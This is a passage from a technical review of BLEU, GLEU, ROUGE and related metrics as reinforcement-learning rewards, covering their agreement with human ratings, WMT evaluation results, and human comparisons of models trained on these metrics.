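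The best guess is the word that appears most often in the references. Under the reinforcement learning objective, the ideal model would always produce the text with the highest average score over the references that might accompany a prompt. A decoding method called minimum Bayes risk approximates that choice without any training. It draws many translations from a model, scores each one against all the others as if they were references, and keeps the one with the highest average. Its results are therefore a guide to what a metric favours when the reference is unknown.

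Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tried this with several metrics, usually drawing 100 translations per sentence. The chosen translations overused very common words, though less than those from beam search, the standard method of looking for the most probable translation. Plain random samples had roughly the right word frequencies. They suggest that a rare word appears in few of the samples, so a translation containing it overlaps less with the rest. Training a model to maximise expected overlap would discourage rare words for the same reason, even when they are the precise ones.

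The length of the chosen translations also depended on the metric. For German to French, the references averaged 20.19 tokens and random samples 19.99. Choosing samples by smoothed sentence-level BLEU reduced the average to 19.55. Choosing them by chrF, which compares character sequences, gave 20.89 when chrF favoured recall and 18.02 when it favoured precision.

Müller and Sennrich then tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair of translations in both directions and taking the harmonic mean. With the recall-heavy chrF, the average length fell from 20.89 to 19.40, so the translations went from too long to too short. They did not test GLEU, which is symmetric by design, but the result is a reason to check output lengths under GLEU rather than assume its symmetry will keep them right.

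### Google's reasons for choosing GLEU

Wu and colleagues justified GLEU by its agreement with corpus-level BLEU, but they gave no correlation coefficient for this agreement and did not report how well GLEU correlates with human ratings.

This is a sensible reason to use GLEU if the aim is a higher BLEU score, but it doesn't show that GLEU measures quality. A score that tracks BLEU closely is likely to share its mistakes, such as ranking "rejected" above a correct paraphrase.

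Indirect evidence suggests that GLEU had the intended effect on length and coverage. Google's decoder corrected for a bias towards short outputs and penalised translations that ignored part of the source sentence. On English-to-French development data, the best settings for these two corrections raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 for a model trained only on likelihood, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model having already learned not to leave out or add material, because either would lower its BLEU or GLEU.

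On the test sets, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but not for English to German, where it went from 24.67 to 24.60 despite an improvement of about 0.4 points on the development data.

Shao, Feng and Chen (2018), in *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation*, trained Chinese-to-English models with BLEU, GLEU and bigram precision as objectives. They used REINFORCE and minimum risk training, a related method that optimises the expected score over a set of candidate translations. GLEU worked best, raising the average BLEU score over four test sets from 34.61 for the starting model to 35.16 with REINFORCE and 35.30 with minimum risk training. This supports Google's choice of GLEU over BLEU as a training signal, at least by the standard Google had set, since Shao and colleagues also judged the results by BLEU.

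### Optimising BLEU and GLEU directly

Policy gradients are noisy, and one can avoid them by replacing the metric with a smooth approximation. Casas, Fonollosa and Costa-jussà (2018), in *A Differentiable BLEU Loss. Analysis and First Results*, did this for both BLEU and GLEU. In place of each output word they used the model's whole probability distribution $p_i$ over the vocabulary at position $i$. The degree of match with the reference word at position $j$ is then the probability that the model gives to that word,

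$$M_{ij} = \langle p_i, r_j\rangle,$$

where $r_j$ is a vector with a 1 for the reference word and 0 for all others. The match between two n-grams is the product of n such terms, $M_{i,j}\,M_{i+1,j+1}\cdots M_{i+n-1,j+n-1}$. Clipping and the usual formulas follow, and every step has a slope that ordinary training can use. When the distributions put all their weight on single words, the results agree with NLTK's to about three decimal places.

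Casas and colleagues first tested a simple task, in which a model consisting only of a grid of adjustable numbers had to reproduce one fixed sequence. Training on GLEU succeeded completely for a sequence of 10 tokens with a vocabulary of 10,000, but the score dropped sharply when they increased the sequence length or the vocabulary size. Training on BLEU never reached a score of 0.4, even in the easiest case. A likely cause is BLEU's geometric mean. Before training, the probability of a 4-gram match is the product of four tiny probabilities, which pulls the whole score towards zero. GLEU adds the matches together, so single-word matches still contribute to the score.

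In the next experiment, a translation-type network was trained to write English sentences backwards. With ordinary likelihood training, it was almost perfect when given the correct preceding words, but its score was unstable and reached about 0.40 BLEU when it had to use its own. Training with the GLEU loss produced poor results, and training with the BLEU loss left the score near zero throughout.

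During training for translation, the model received the reference's earlier words as input and learned to output the previous reference word at every step. It scored very well in training and very poorly in testing. On the budget sentence, this would reproduce the first seven words one position late. No word would be in its correct position, but GLEU would be 22/26, or 0.85, because n-gram matches count wherever they occur. Likelihood training prevents this copying because it requires a particular word at each position. Reinforcement learning also prevents it if the model generates each word from its own earlier output and never receives the reference as input.

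Casas and colleagues switched to a network that did not receive the reference as input, but its translations were also poor. They attribute the failure to averaging. An n-gram score rewards each output position for matching any word of the reference, so training pulls every position in several directions at once. They illustrate this with a reference of two bits, 0 and 1, and a loss that compares each output value $h$ with both bits:

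$$-\sum_{j}\left[r_j \log h + (1-r_j)\log(1-h)\right].$$

This is smallest when $h$ equals the average of the reference bits, so both outputs settle at 0.5 and neither is right.

The diagnosis does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because a sampled text contains actual words, not blends of words such as "committee" and "budget". It also does not rule out every differentiable n-gram objective. Shao and colleagues built smooth objectives too, but they let the model choose its most probable word at each step and counted that word in proportion to its probability. They also started from a model that could already translate. BLEU on the test sets rose from 34.61 to 35.25 with their version of BLEU and to 35.40 with their version of GLEU, which kept precision and dropped recall.

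Bigram precision did best in this setting, at 36.11, and the other n-gram lengths and combinations tested brought no significant improvement over it. The training objective therefore did not need the 4-grams that make sentence-level BLEU erratic, even though the final measure was BLEU. A two-word output gets a perfect bigram precision if that bigram appears in the reference, so bigram precision alone would be a risky reward for a longer or less constrained training run.

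## How closely the scores agree with human ratings

A metric can replace human ratings only if it ranks texts roughly as people would. To check this, researchers score a set of outputs with the metric and calculate how closely the scores agree with human ratings of the same outputs. Most of the evidence here concerns translation, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics with human ratings every year since 2007.

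BLEU agrees with human ratings fairly well when ranking whole translation systems by their average scores, but much less well when ranking individual translations. Reinforcement learning rewards each text separately, so agreement on individual texts (segment-level agreement) matters more for training than agreement on averages (system-level agreement).

### Measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For metric scores $x_i$ and human ratings $y_i$, it is

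$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

One unusual system can dominate the correlation between BLEU and human ratings. Suppose people give five systems average ratings of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 40, and BLEU gives them 31, 30, 30, 31 and 10. Over the first four systems the correlation is exactly 0, so BLEU doesn't help choose among them. Over all five it is 0.995, because people and BLEU both score the fifth system far below the rest.

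Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau use only the order of the scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the item that raters prefer higher than the other. Without ties it equals $(1+\tau)/2$, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a tau of 0.

Rank-based measures have the opposite weakness to Pearson's correlation, since they penalise a metric as much for swapping two nearly equal systems as for ranking the worst system above the best. WMT has changed its official measure several times for reasons like these, so figures from different years are often not comparable.

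### Why averages agree better than single texts

Suppose that readers slightly prefer system A to system B. On any one text, the metric's score for A minus its score for B is a small average advantage $\delta$ plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the probability that A has the higher average over $n$ texts is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

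where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a metric that favours A on 55% of individual texts, this gives the following probabilities.

| Number of texts averaged | Probability that A scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

A metric that is only slightly better than chance on a single text can be almost always right on a test set of 500, so a high system-level correlation is little evidence that the metric works well on single texts.

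Averaging scores over a test set only removes errors that vary from text to text. If a metric consistently underrates a certain way of writing, a larger test set makes a wrong ranking more certain.

Random and consistent errors in the scores both matter in training. Each update uses a limited number of texts, so low segment-level agreement makes the updates noisy, but random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of updates. Consistent errors push the model in the same direction every time. A correlation coefficient combines both kinds of error into one number, so it can't show how much of the disagreement would cancel out.

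### Different texts with the same score

Some of BLEU's consistent errors follow from its formula. In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculated how many ways one can rearrange a translation without lowering its score. They cut the translation wherever two neighbouring words do not form a bigram from the reference. Every matching n-gram lies inside one of the pieces, so shuffling the pieces can't destroy a match. A translation with $k$ words and $b$ matching bigrams falls into $k-b$ pieces, which can be put in

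$$(k-b)!$$

different orders. Their example had 18 tokens, counting punctuation, and 10 matching bigrams, so there were 8 pieces and 40,320 orders. For some translations in a 2005 evaluation, the number exceeded $10^{73}$.

The same argument applies to GLEU and ROUGE-2, since they also count n-grams wherever they occur. The earlier output "the committee passed the new budget friday" has seven words and three matching bigrams. Its four pieces can be put in 24 orders, including "friday the new budget passed the committee", and all 24 have the same BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-2 scores.

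A translation has fewer harmless rearrangements the closer it is to the reference. A perfect match is a single piece, so it has only one order. The problem is worst for poor outputs, or for good outputs that use different words from the reference.

Two translations from the 2005 evaluation illustrate the second case. The references described Iran boycotting a conference after Jordan's king accused it of meddling in Iraq. One system produced a garbled sentence that did not mention the boycott. It shared 27 words, 20 bigrams, 15 3-grams and 10 4-grams with the references. Another system wrote that Iran's representative "will not attend" and used "interfering" instead of "meddling". The corresponding counts for its sentence were 24, 19, 15 and 12, so BLEU would score the two sentences similarly. Two judges rated how much of the meaning each sentence kept, giving the first 3 and 2 out of 5 and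 the second 5 and 4.

### BLEU's record on whole systems

Part of the original case for BLEU was that it ranked five Chinese-to-English systems in the same order as people did. But in the 2005 evaluation, the Arabic-to-English entry that people ranked first came sixth out of seven on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues report that the squared Pearson correlation ($R^2$) between BLEU and human ratings of meaning was 0.14 for all seven entries and 0.87 without this one. For ratings of fluency, removing the entry raised $R^2$ from 0.002 to 0.74.

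The entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were similar statistical systems trained on the same data. BLEU seemed able to compare systems of the same kind with each other, but not with an entry whose translations were worded differently.

Callison-Burch and colleagues tested this idea with Systran, a translation program that used hand-written rules. They trained statistical systems on different amounts of data and chose one, trained on 1/64 of the full set, whose BLEU score was slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated each system's translations of 300 French sentences. Their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underrated Systran, an error that would not shrink with more test sentences.

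*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter graded them on a scale that medical researchers use to decide whether a quick measurement, such as viral load, can replace a direct measure of health. A correlation of at least 0.85 counts as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and anything lower as low. Most of BLEU's correlations were medium or high for whole translation systems but poor for individual translations. For programs that generate text from data, they were poor for both whole systems and individual texts.

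Even the system-level figures varied widely. Between 2007 and 2016, the correlations WMT reported for news translation ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German-to-English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English-to-German. WMT changed from rank correlation to Pearson's in 2014, but the figures had already varied this much before then. Reiter concludes that it is hard to predict whether BLEU will agree with people in a new setting.

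Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU with how well people could do a task using the text, and all its correlations were low or negative. None measured the effect on people using a deployed system. In this literature, "human judgement" nearly always means ratings collected for a study.

### Outliers and small differences

High system-level correlations can also come from a few very bad systems, as in the five-system example. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in the 2019 WMT data. They identified outliers from human ratings alone, by measuring how far each system lay from the median:

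$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\left(|s - \text{median}(s)|\right)}.$$

They removed systems with $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5 and recalculated the correlations. The table compares BLEU with YiSi-1, a metric that uses a neural language model to measure similarity of meaning.

| Translation direction | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, no outliers | YiSi-1, all systems | YiSi-1, no outliers |
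|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Chinese to English | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Lithuanian to English | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

For English to German, two outliers among the 22 systems made BLEU's correlation with human ratings look almost as high as YiSi-1's. When they were removed, the correlation for a different implementation of BLEU fell even further, from 0.92 to 0.42. Removing outliers doesn't always lower the correlation, though. In the Gujarati case, the metrics had scored a bad system too highly, and removing it hid that error by raising the correlation.

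Correlations over a few systems are also unstable. For German to English, BLEU had a correlation of −1 with human ratings over the top four systems and 1 over those ranked second to fifth, even though the two sets share three systems. Mathur and colleagues therefore doubt that such small samples can show whether metrics get worse as translation improves.

They also compared gains in BLEU with human ratings across 1,362 pairs of systems. A gain of one or two points, the size that most papers reported, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Even when the difference was three to five points, human ratings showed no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Each of the five metrics they compared, including BLEU and YiSi-1, made more than half of its errors on pairs that the other four also got wrong.

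Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reach a similar figure for newer systems in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They estimate that BLEU has to differ by 3.0 points before there is an 80% chance of a significant difference in human ratings. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.97 points in Google's English-to-French system and, with GLEU as the reward, by less than one point in Shao and colleagues' Chinese-to-English system. Gains of that size are weak evidence that readers would notice an improvement.

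BLEU can still be useful for ranking systems. In a comparison of nine systems, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that chrF and document-level BLEU each had a tau of 0.67 with human ratings under one condition and 0.89 under another. If there were no ties, six of the 36 pairs of systems were in the wrong order under the first condition and two under the second. Learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, agreed less well. One possible reason is that the reference-free ones gave all nine systems very similar scores, so small fluctuations could change the ranking.

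### Single translations in 2025

The 2025 WMT evaluation tested 48 automatic scorers on translations from about 20 systems per language pair. For most languages, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then rated it from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect). The organisers chose difficult source texts and gave priority to those whose translations varied most between systems.

At the segment level, Lavie and colleagues compared only translations of the same source text. This is close to what GRPO does when it compares several outputs for one prompt. Their measure also handles ties:

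$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied by both}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Metrics such as BLEU seldom give two texts exactly the same score, so the evaluation counts a difference below some threshold as a tie. It uses the threshold that gives the metric its best accuracy.

At the system level they used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this measure compares a p-value from the human ratings with one from the metric:

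$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over pairs of } \left(1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|\right).$$

A metric does well if its scores indicate which system is better with about the same certainty as the annotators' ratings. The table gives the averages for the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

| Scorer | What it uses | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |
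| chrF | matching character sequences | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on word fragments | 0.551 | 0.784 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3 model | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | matching word sequences | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET22 | a network trained on human ratings | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1 | a general language model as judge | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| COMETKiwi22 | a trained network with no reference | 0.484 | 0.526 |
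| Sentinel-src | the source text only | 0.193 | 0.509 |

Sentinel-src, in the last row, scores only the source, so it gives every translation of that source the same score. Its segment-level accuracy of 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs that the annotators tied. A metric that ordered pairs at random, without predicting ties, would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. BLEU's accuracy of 0.543 is higher, but it means that BLEU correctly ordered at most about two thirds of the pairs on which annotators had a preference.

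Results differed between languages. Lavie and colleagues collected a second set of ratings for most of them, and BLEU's segment-level accuracy against that set ranged from 0.44 for Czech to Ukrainian to 0.68 for English to Icelandic. Random guessing would give about 0.40 and 0.44 respectively, so for Czech to Ukrainian, BLEU was only slightly better than chance at choosing between two translations.

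These old metrics did surprisingly well compared with the others, since learned metrics had been stronger in other recent years. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the difficult texts, the wider range of languages and the use of whole paragraphs instead of sentences. Paragraphs probably help BLEU in particular, because a long text is unlikely to have no 4-gram match. The figure may therefore overstate agreement with human ratings when the rewarded texts are very short.

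BLEU also needed good references. Its system-level accuracy was 0.15 lower for languages with relatively weak references than for those where the reference was the best translation available. The accuracy of YiSi-1 and chrF fell by similar amounts, and that of GPT-4.1 by only 0.03. Poor references in a training set would probably weaken an n-gram reward in the same way.

BLEU also missed some complete failures, such as translations into the wrong language, dialect or script. Some systems, for example, wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether a low score could identify translations that annotators had rated below 10 out of 100. They measured success by F1, which balances finding the failures against avoiding false alarms. On Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, the language model Claude 4 reached 73% and BLEU reached 18%.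 On Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the second annotator reached 78% and BLEU reached 39%.

The evaluation did not include GLEU, and Wu and colleagues did not report how well it correlates with human ratings when they introduced it. Three similar metrics, BLEU, spBLEU and chrF, count different units and combine them differently, yet their segment-level accuracies are within 0.011 of each other. GLEU would therefore probably score similarly on paragraphs. It might do better than BLEU on single short sentences, where it still gives credit for partial matches, but only a direct comparison with human ratings could confirm that.

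### Newer judges and closer comparisons

Language models have since become much better at judging single translations. The 2026 round of the evaluation kept the previous year's general design and, according to WMT (2026), focused mainly on judging translations in context. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces results from the round for eight translation directions. The segment-level measure is now a Pearson correlation between differences, which shows whether the metric scores two translations far apart when people do. The numbers are therefore not comparable with those for 2025.

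| Scorer | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET XXL, a larger learned metric | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

spBLEU's agreement with human ratings is only 0.04 below the Gemini judge's at the system level, but 0.17 below it at the segment level. Using spBLEU instead of the judge would therefore lose little accuracy when ranking eight or ten finished systems, but much more when computing a reward for each text.

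Most learned metrics did not have the same advantage. COMET22 was only slightly ahead of chrF, and two others were behind spBLEU. In a separate analysis of outputs from 37 systems in the 2025 evaluation, *In the Blind* (2026) found that three learned metrics (MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET) agreed with human preferences on only 56–58% of pairs. This is no better than the 58–62% that Chen and Cherry measured for BLEU on older translations, though the two sets of texts differ too much to compare fairly. Still, neural metrics do not always agree well with human judgement on single texts.

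Agreement depends at least as much on how far apart the texts are in quality. *In the Blind* reports these Pearson correlations with human scores for the best-rated translation of each paragraph: 0.495 for MetricX, 0.166 for xCOMET and 0.071 for CometKiwi. All three metrics correlated more strongly with human scores when the analysis also included weaker translations.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes the same pattern in a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher, and the pairs are split into easy and hard by the gap between the ratings. Language models were almost perfect on the easy pairs. On the hard ones, GPT-4o chose correctly between 61% and 80% of the time, depending on the languages. CometKiwi, a much smaller and older metric, ranged from 59% to 86%.

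Reinforcement learning mostly produces pairs of outputs that are hard to rank. The WMT figures come from about 20 systems, some much better than others, while the outputs in a GRPO group all come from one model answering one prompt. Segment-level agreement with human ratings is probably lower within such a group than in the published figures, although none of these studies measured it.

### How well people agree with each other

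Human raters disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement any metric can show with their ratings. The Tencent team asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

This makes it very hard for one person to detect small differences in quality. If the annotators' errors were independent, the difference between one person's scores for two translations would have a standard deviation of about 22 points. That person would correctly order two translations that truly differed by 5 points only 59% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because some annotators are stricter than others, and strictness doesn't affect which translation they prefer.

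Experts revised the ten annotators' scores and averaged them to produce a standard for comparison. On average, an annotator agreed with this standard on 54.7% of pairs, and the best annotator agreed on 61.3%. Tencent's own automatic judge agreed with it on 59.9%, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators. The comparison may favour the annotators, since their own scores went into the standard.

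On texts of similar quality, a segment-level accuracy of 60% may be as good as asking one professional, so it is not necessarily a failure. A metric could in principle do better than one person at matching the average of many people's ratings, which is more reliable than any individual's.

When several people rate a text, some of their mistakes cancel out, but BLEU gives the same text the same score every time, so rerunning it doesn't reduce its error. This difference matters for training. Tencent's judge was also far more consistent than the annotators, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, but that helps only if its scores are right.

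### Summarisation

Translations of a sentence have to convey the same content, but two good summaries of an article may select different facts. A good summary can therefore share few bigrams with the reference because it covers different facts, as well as because it uses different wording. BLEU's results in translation do not show how well ROUGE-2 agrees with human ratings of summaries.

Reiter's review contains only six correlations between BLEU and human ratings for tasks other than translation and generating text from data. Five were low, and the sixth, from Yvette Graham's 2015 study of summarisation metrics, was high. A high correlation for BLEU does not establish one for ROUGE-2. ROUGE is a large family of scores ("192 shades of ROUGE" in Graham's title), and some may agree with human ratings better than others. One result also can't settle how well BLEU or ROUGE-2 would do on single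 summaries.

ROUGE-2 is even less suited to measuring whether a summary is faithful to its article, because the score never uses the article. In SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages, raters judged, among other things, whether the article supported everything in the summary. Gehrmann reports that they agreed with each other 73% of the time on this yes-or-no question.

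Gehrmann gave several language models the annotators' instructions and compared their answers with the human ones on 7,793 summaries. The models matched the human answers on 70% to 74% of the summaries, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.50. A model trained specifically on SEAHORSE reached a correlation of 0.59. Two of the most capable language models agreed with each other 89% of the time, much more often than human raters did, so they probably relied on similar clues and made many of the same mistakes.

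These judges could at least compare the summary with the article. An unsupported claim lowers the ROUGE-2 score only if it reduces the overlap with the reference. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who used a reward model for training, also compared ROUGE with people's choices between summaries.

### Agreement on texts trained to score well

Most of these correlations describe ordinary outputs, and they may not hold once a model has learned to write for the metric.

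The 2025 WMT data allow a partial test of this problem. Some of the translation systems had been trained with automatic metrics, for example as part of a reward. Lavie and colleagues recalculated system-level agreement using only systems that were unlikely to have been trained this way, mainly general language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to have trained on metrics |
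|---|---|---|
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |

Excluding the tuned systems improved the agreement of COMET22 and MetricX-25 with human ratings but hardly changed that of BLEU and chrF. Lavie and colleagues expected this pattern because developers now tend to optimise for learned metrics and rarely for n-gram overlap. They warn against evaluating a system with a metric that was used in any way in its training.

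With all systems included, BLEU was 0.061 ahead of COMET22, and without the tuned systems the two were level. BLEU's good showing in 2025 may therefore be because developers had optimised some of the translations for metrics like COMET22 but not for BLEU. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Removing systems also changes the range of quality in the sample, and some scorers that nobody is likely to have trained on moved by several points in either direction.

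BLEU can still agree with human ratings after systems have been tuned on it. Callison-Burch and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.87 between BLEU scores and human ratings for the six similar systems in the 2005 evaluation, most of which had used BLEU to set their weights. But six systems are a small sample, and this tuning only adjusted the weights of existing features. Reinforcement learning can change the probability of every word a model generates, so it has far more room to find texts that BLEU overrates.

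## Training on the metric and then asking people

If a metric agrees with people on existing texts, that is only indirect evidence that it works as a reward. A more direct test is to train a model on the metric and ask people to compare its outputs with those of a copy trained only on likelihood. Several groups trained models on metrics between 2015 and 2017, though some did not include the human comparison.

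### MIXER's gradual schedule

Ranzato and colleagues did the first part, training on the metric. REINFORCE did not converge from a random start, so they designed MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), which moves a model from likelihood (cross-entropy) training to reinforcement learning a few words at a time, starting from the end of the text.

For headlines, the model first trains on likelihood alone for 20 epochs (passes through the data). For the next five epochs, likelihood training continues on all but the last two positions, where the model still receives the reference's words. The model generates the last two words itself, the metric scores the result, and REINFORCE adjusts the model's choice of those two words. Five epochs later the model generates the last four words, then the last six, and so on. If texts have at most $T$ words and each stage adds $\Delta$ words, at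 stage $k$ likelihood covers the first $T-k\Delta$ positions and REINFORCE covers the last $k\Delta$. With headlines of up to 15 words and a $\Delta$ of 2, the switch to REINFORCE takes seven or eight stages. For translation, the best settings were 25 epochs of likelihood training and a $\Delta$ of 3.

Starting at the end keeps the search small while the model is learning to use the reward. The headline model had a vocabulary of 6,828 words, which allows about 47 million two-word endings but more than $10^{57}$ headlines of 15 words. The initial likelihood training narrows the choice much further. In one of the datasets, a trained language model effectively chooses among about 50 words at each step, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained one.

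The table compares MIXER with plain likelihood training and with the simpler remedy for exposure bias, which feeds the model some of its own words as input but keeps the reference as the target.

| Task | Score | Likelihood | Own words as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German-to-English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

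In translation, the simpler remedy achieved 80% of MIXER's improvement without using BLEU as a reward, so most of MIXER's gain may come from practice continuing its own text. The remedy lowered the score on headlines, where the reward seems to have mattered more.

Training the headline model on BLEU raised both BLEU and ROUGE-2, and the ROUGE-2 gain was about two thirds of the gain from training on ROUGE-2 itself. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU, so the ROUGE-trained model scored higher than the BLEU-trained one on ROUGE-2 but far lower on BLEU.

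Ranzato and colleagues did not ask readers to judge MIXER's outputs, but their samples show why this would have been worthwhile. One article began with a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical extra measures. MIXER's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which states the condition as a fact. The headline shares "greece" and "radical" with the reference, "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action", and an n-gram score cannot directly penalise the change of meaning.

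### A large gain that people noticed

*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) contains the clearest early success. Minimum risk training, as described earlier, optimises the expected score over a set of candidate translations. Here the set consisted of up to 100 samples from the model plus the reference, and the score was smoothed sentence-level BLEU. Each candidate $y$ in the set $S$ had the weight

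$$Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}},$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0.005. An exponent this small makes the weights nearly equal. If the model considers one translation $10^{20}$ times as likely as another, its weight is only 1.26 times as large.

On five Chinese-to-English test sets, BLEU rose by between 5.2 and 7.2 points. More likelihood training would not have achieved this, because the likelihood model's BLEU on validation data peaked after about 20 hours and then fell. The edit rate (the number of edits needed to match the reference, relative to the reference's length) also fell, from 60.85% to 53.48%. Training on BLEU lowered the edit rate slightly more than training on a sentence-level version of the edit rate itself, which brought it to 53.83%.

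Two evaluators then compared the old and new translations of 100 randomly chosen sentences without knowing which was which. One preferred the new translation for 54 sentences and the old one for 22. The other preferred the new one for 53 and the old one for 25. The sample is small, but chance would produce gaps this large less than 1% of the time.

A sample translation shows the kind of error that BLEU training corrected. In the reference, a delegation included "two senate foreign affairs policy assistants". The likelihood model produced "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", and the BLEU-trained model produced "two senate foreign policy assistants". Correcting an omission like this adds several n-grams that match the reference and also makes the translation more accurate.

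The experiment does not isolate the effect of BLEU as a reward, though, because the reference was always among the candidates. It had a perfect score, so training pushed the model towards it directly, much as likelihood training does. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own outputs. The gains for English to French and English to German were much smaller, at 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the evaluators did not compare those translations.

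### Google's test of GLEU

The Google team began with a much stronger model. Its English-to-French system scored 38.95 BLEU before reinforcement learning, while the corresponding likelihood model in the minimum-risk experiment scored 29.88 on the same year's news test. Wu and colleagues sampled 15 translations per sentence, rewarded them with GLEU, and kept a small amount of likelihood training in the objective:

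$$J_{\text{mixed}} = 0.017\,J_{\text{likelihood}} + J_{\text{GLEU}}.$$

They continued until BLEU stopped improving on development data, which for English to French took about three days after six days of likelihood training.

The human evaluation used an ensemble, which pooled the predictions of eight models. Raters fluent in both languages saw 500 source sentences, each with four translations side by side, and scored every translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

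| English-to-French translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points and the average rating fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

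A rough calculation helps weigh the first two. If the difference between a sentence's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 500 sentences would be accurate to within about 0.09 points, so the true change could be anywhere between −0.11 and 0.07. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one had raised ratings by 0.18 points for each point of BLEU. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added 0.14 points, which this test would probably have detected. But the rate may not carry over, because BLEU is poor at comparing systems of different kinds. The test could also easily have missed a real improvement of 0.05 points.

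The raters were another source of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues disagreed with some of the scores and noted that even bilingual raters did not always understand a sentence well enough to judge its translation. In a separate evaluation, human translations averaged only about 5 out of 6. Careless ratings would make a small improvement harder to see, but would not normally make a large one look like a slight decline.

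The human evaluation did not include English to German, where reinforcement learning made little difference to BLEU. The ensemble's score rose only from 26.20 to 26.30, and single models did not improve on average.

The team then left reinforcement learning (RL) out of its experiments on Google's much larger production datasets, because the results "cast doubt on whether RL improves the real translation quality". On those datasets, neural models trained without RL reduced translation errors by about 60% compared with the phrase-based system, according to human raters.

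### Captions with several references

Image captioning gave a more favourable result. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) used a weighted sum of the caption metrics BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr and METEOR as the reward. Three raters graded each caption as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority vote set the grade.

People rated 38% of the likelihood model's captions for 492 images as at least okay. The model trained on the combined metrics did better, and a difference that large would arise by chance only 0.3% of the time. Both models were still far below human captions, 87% of which were rated at least okay.

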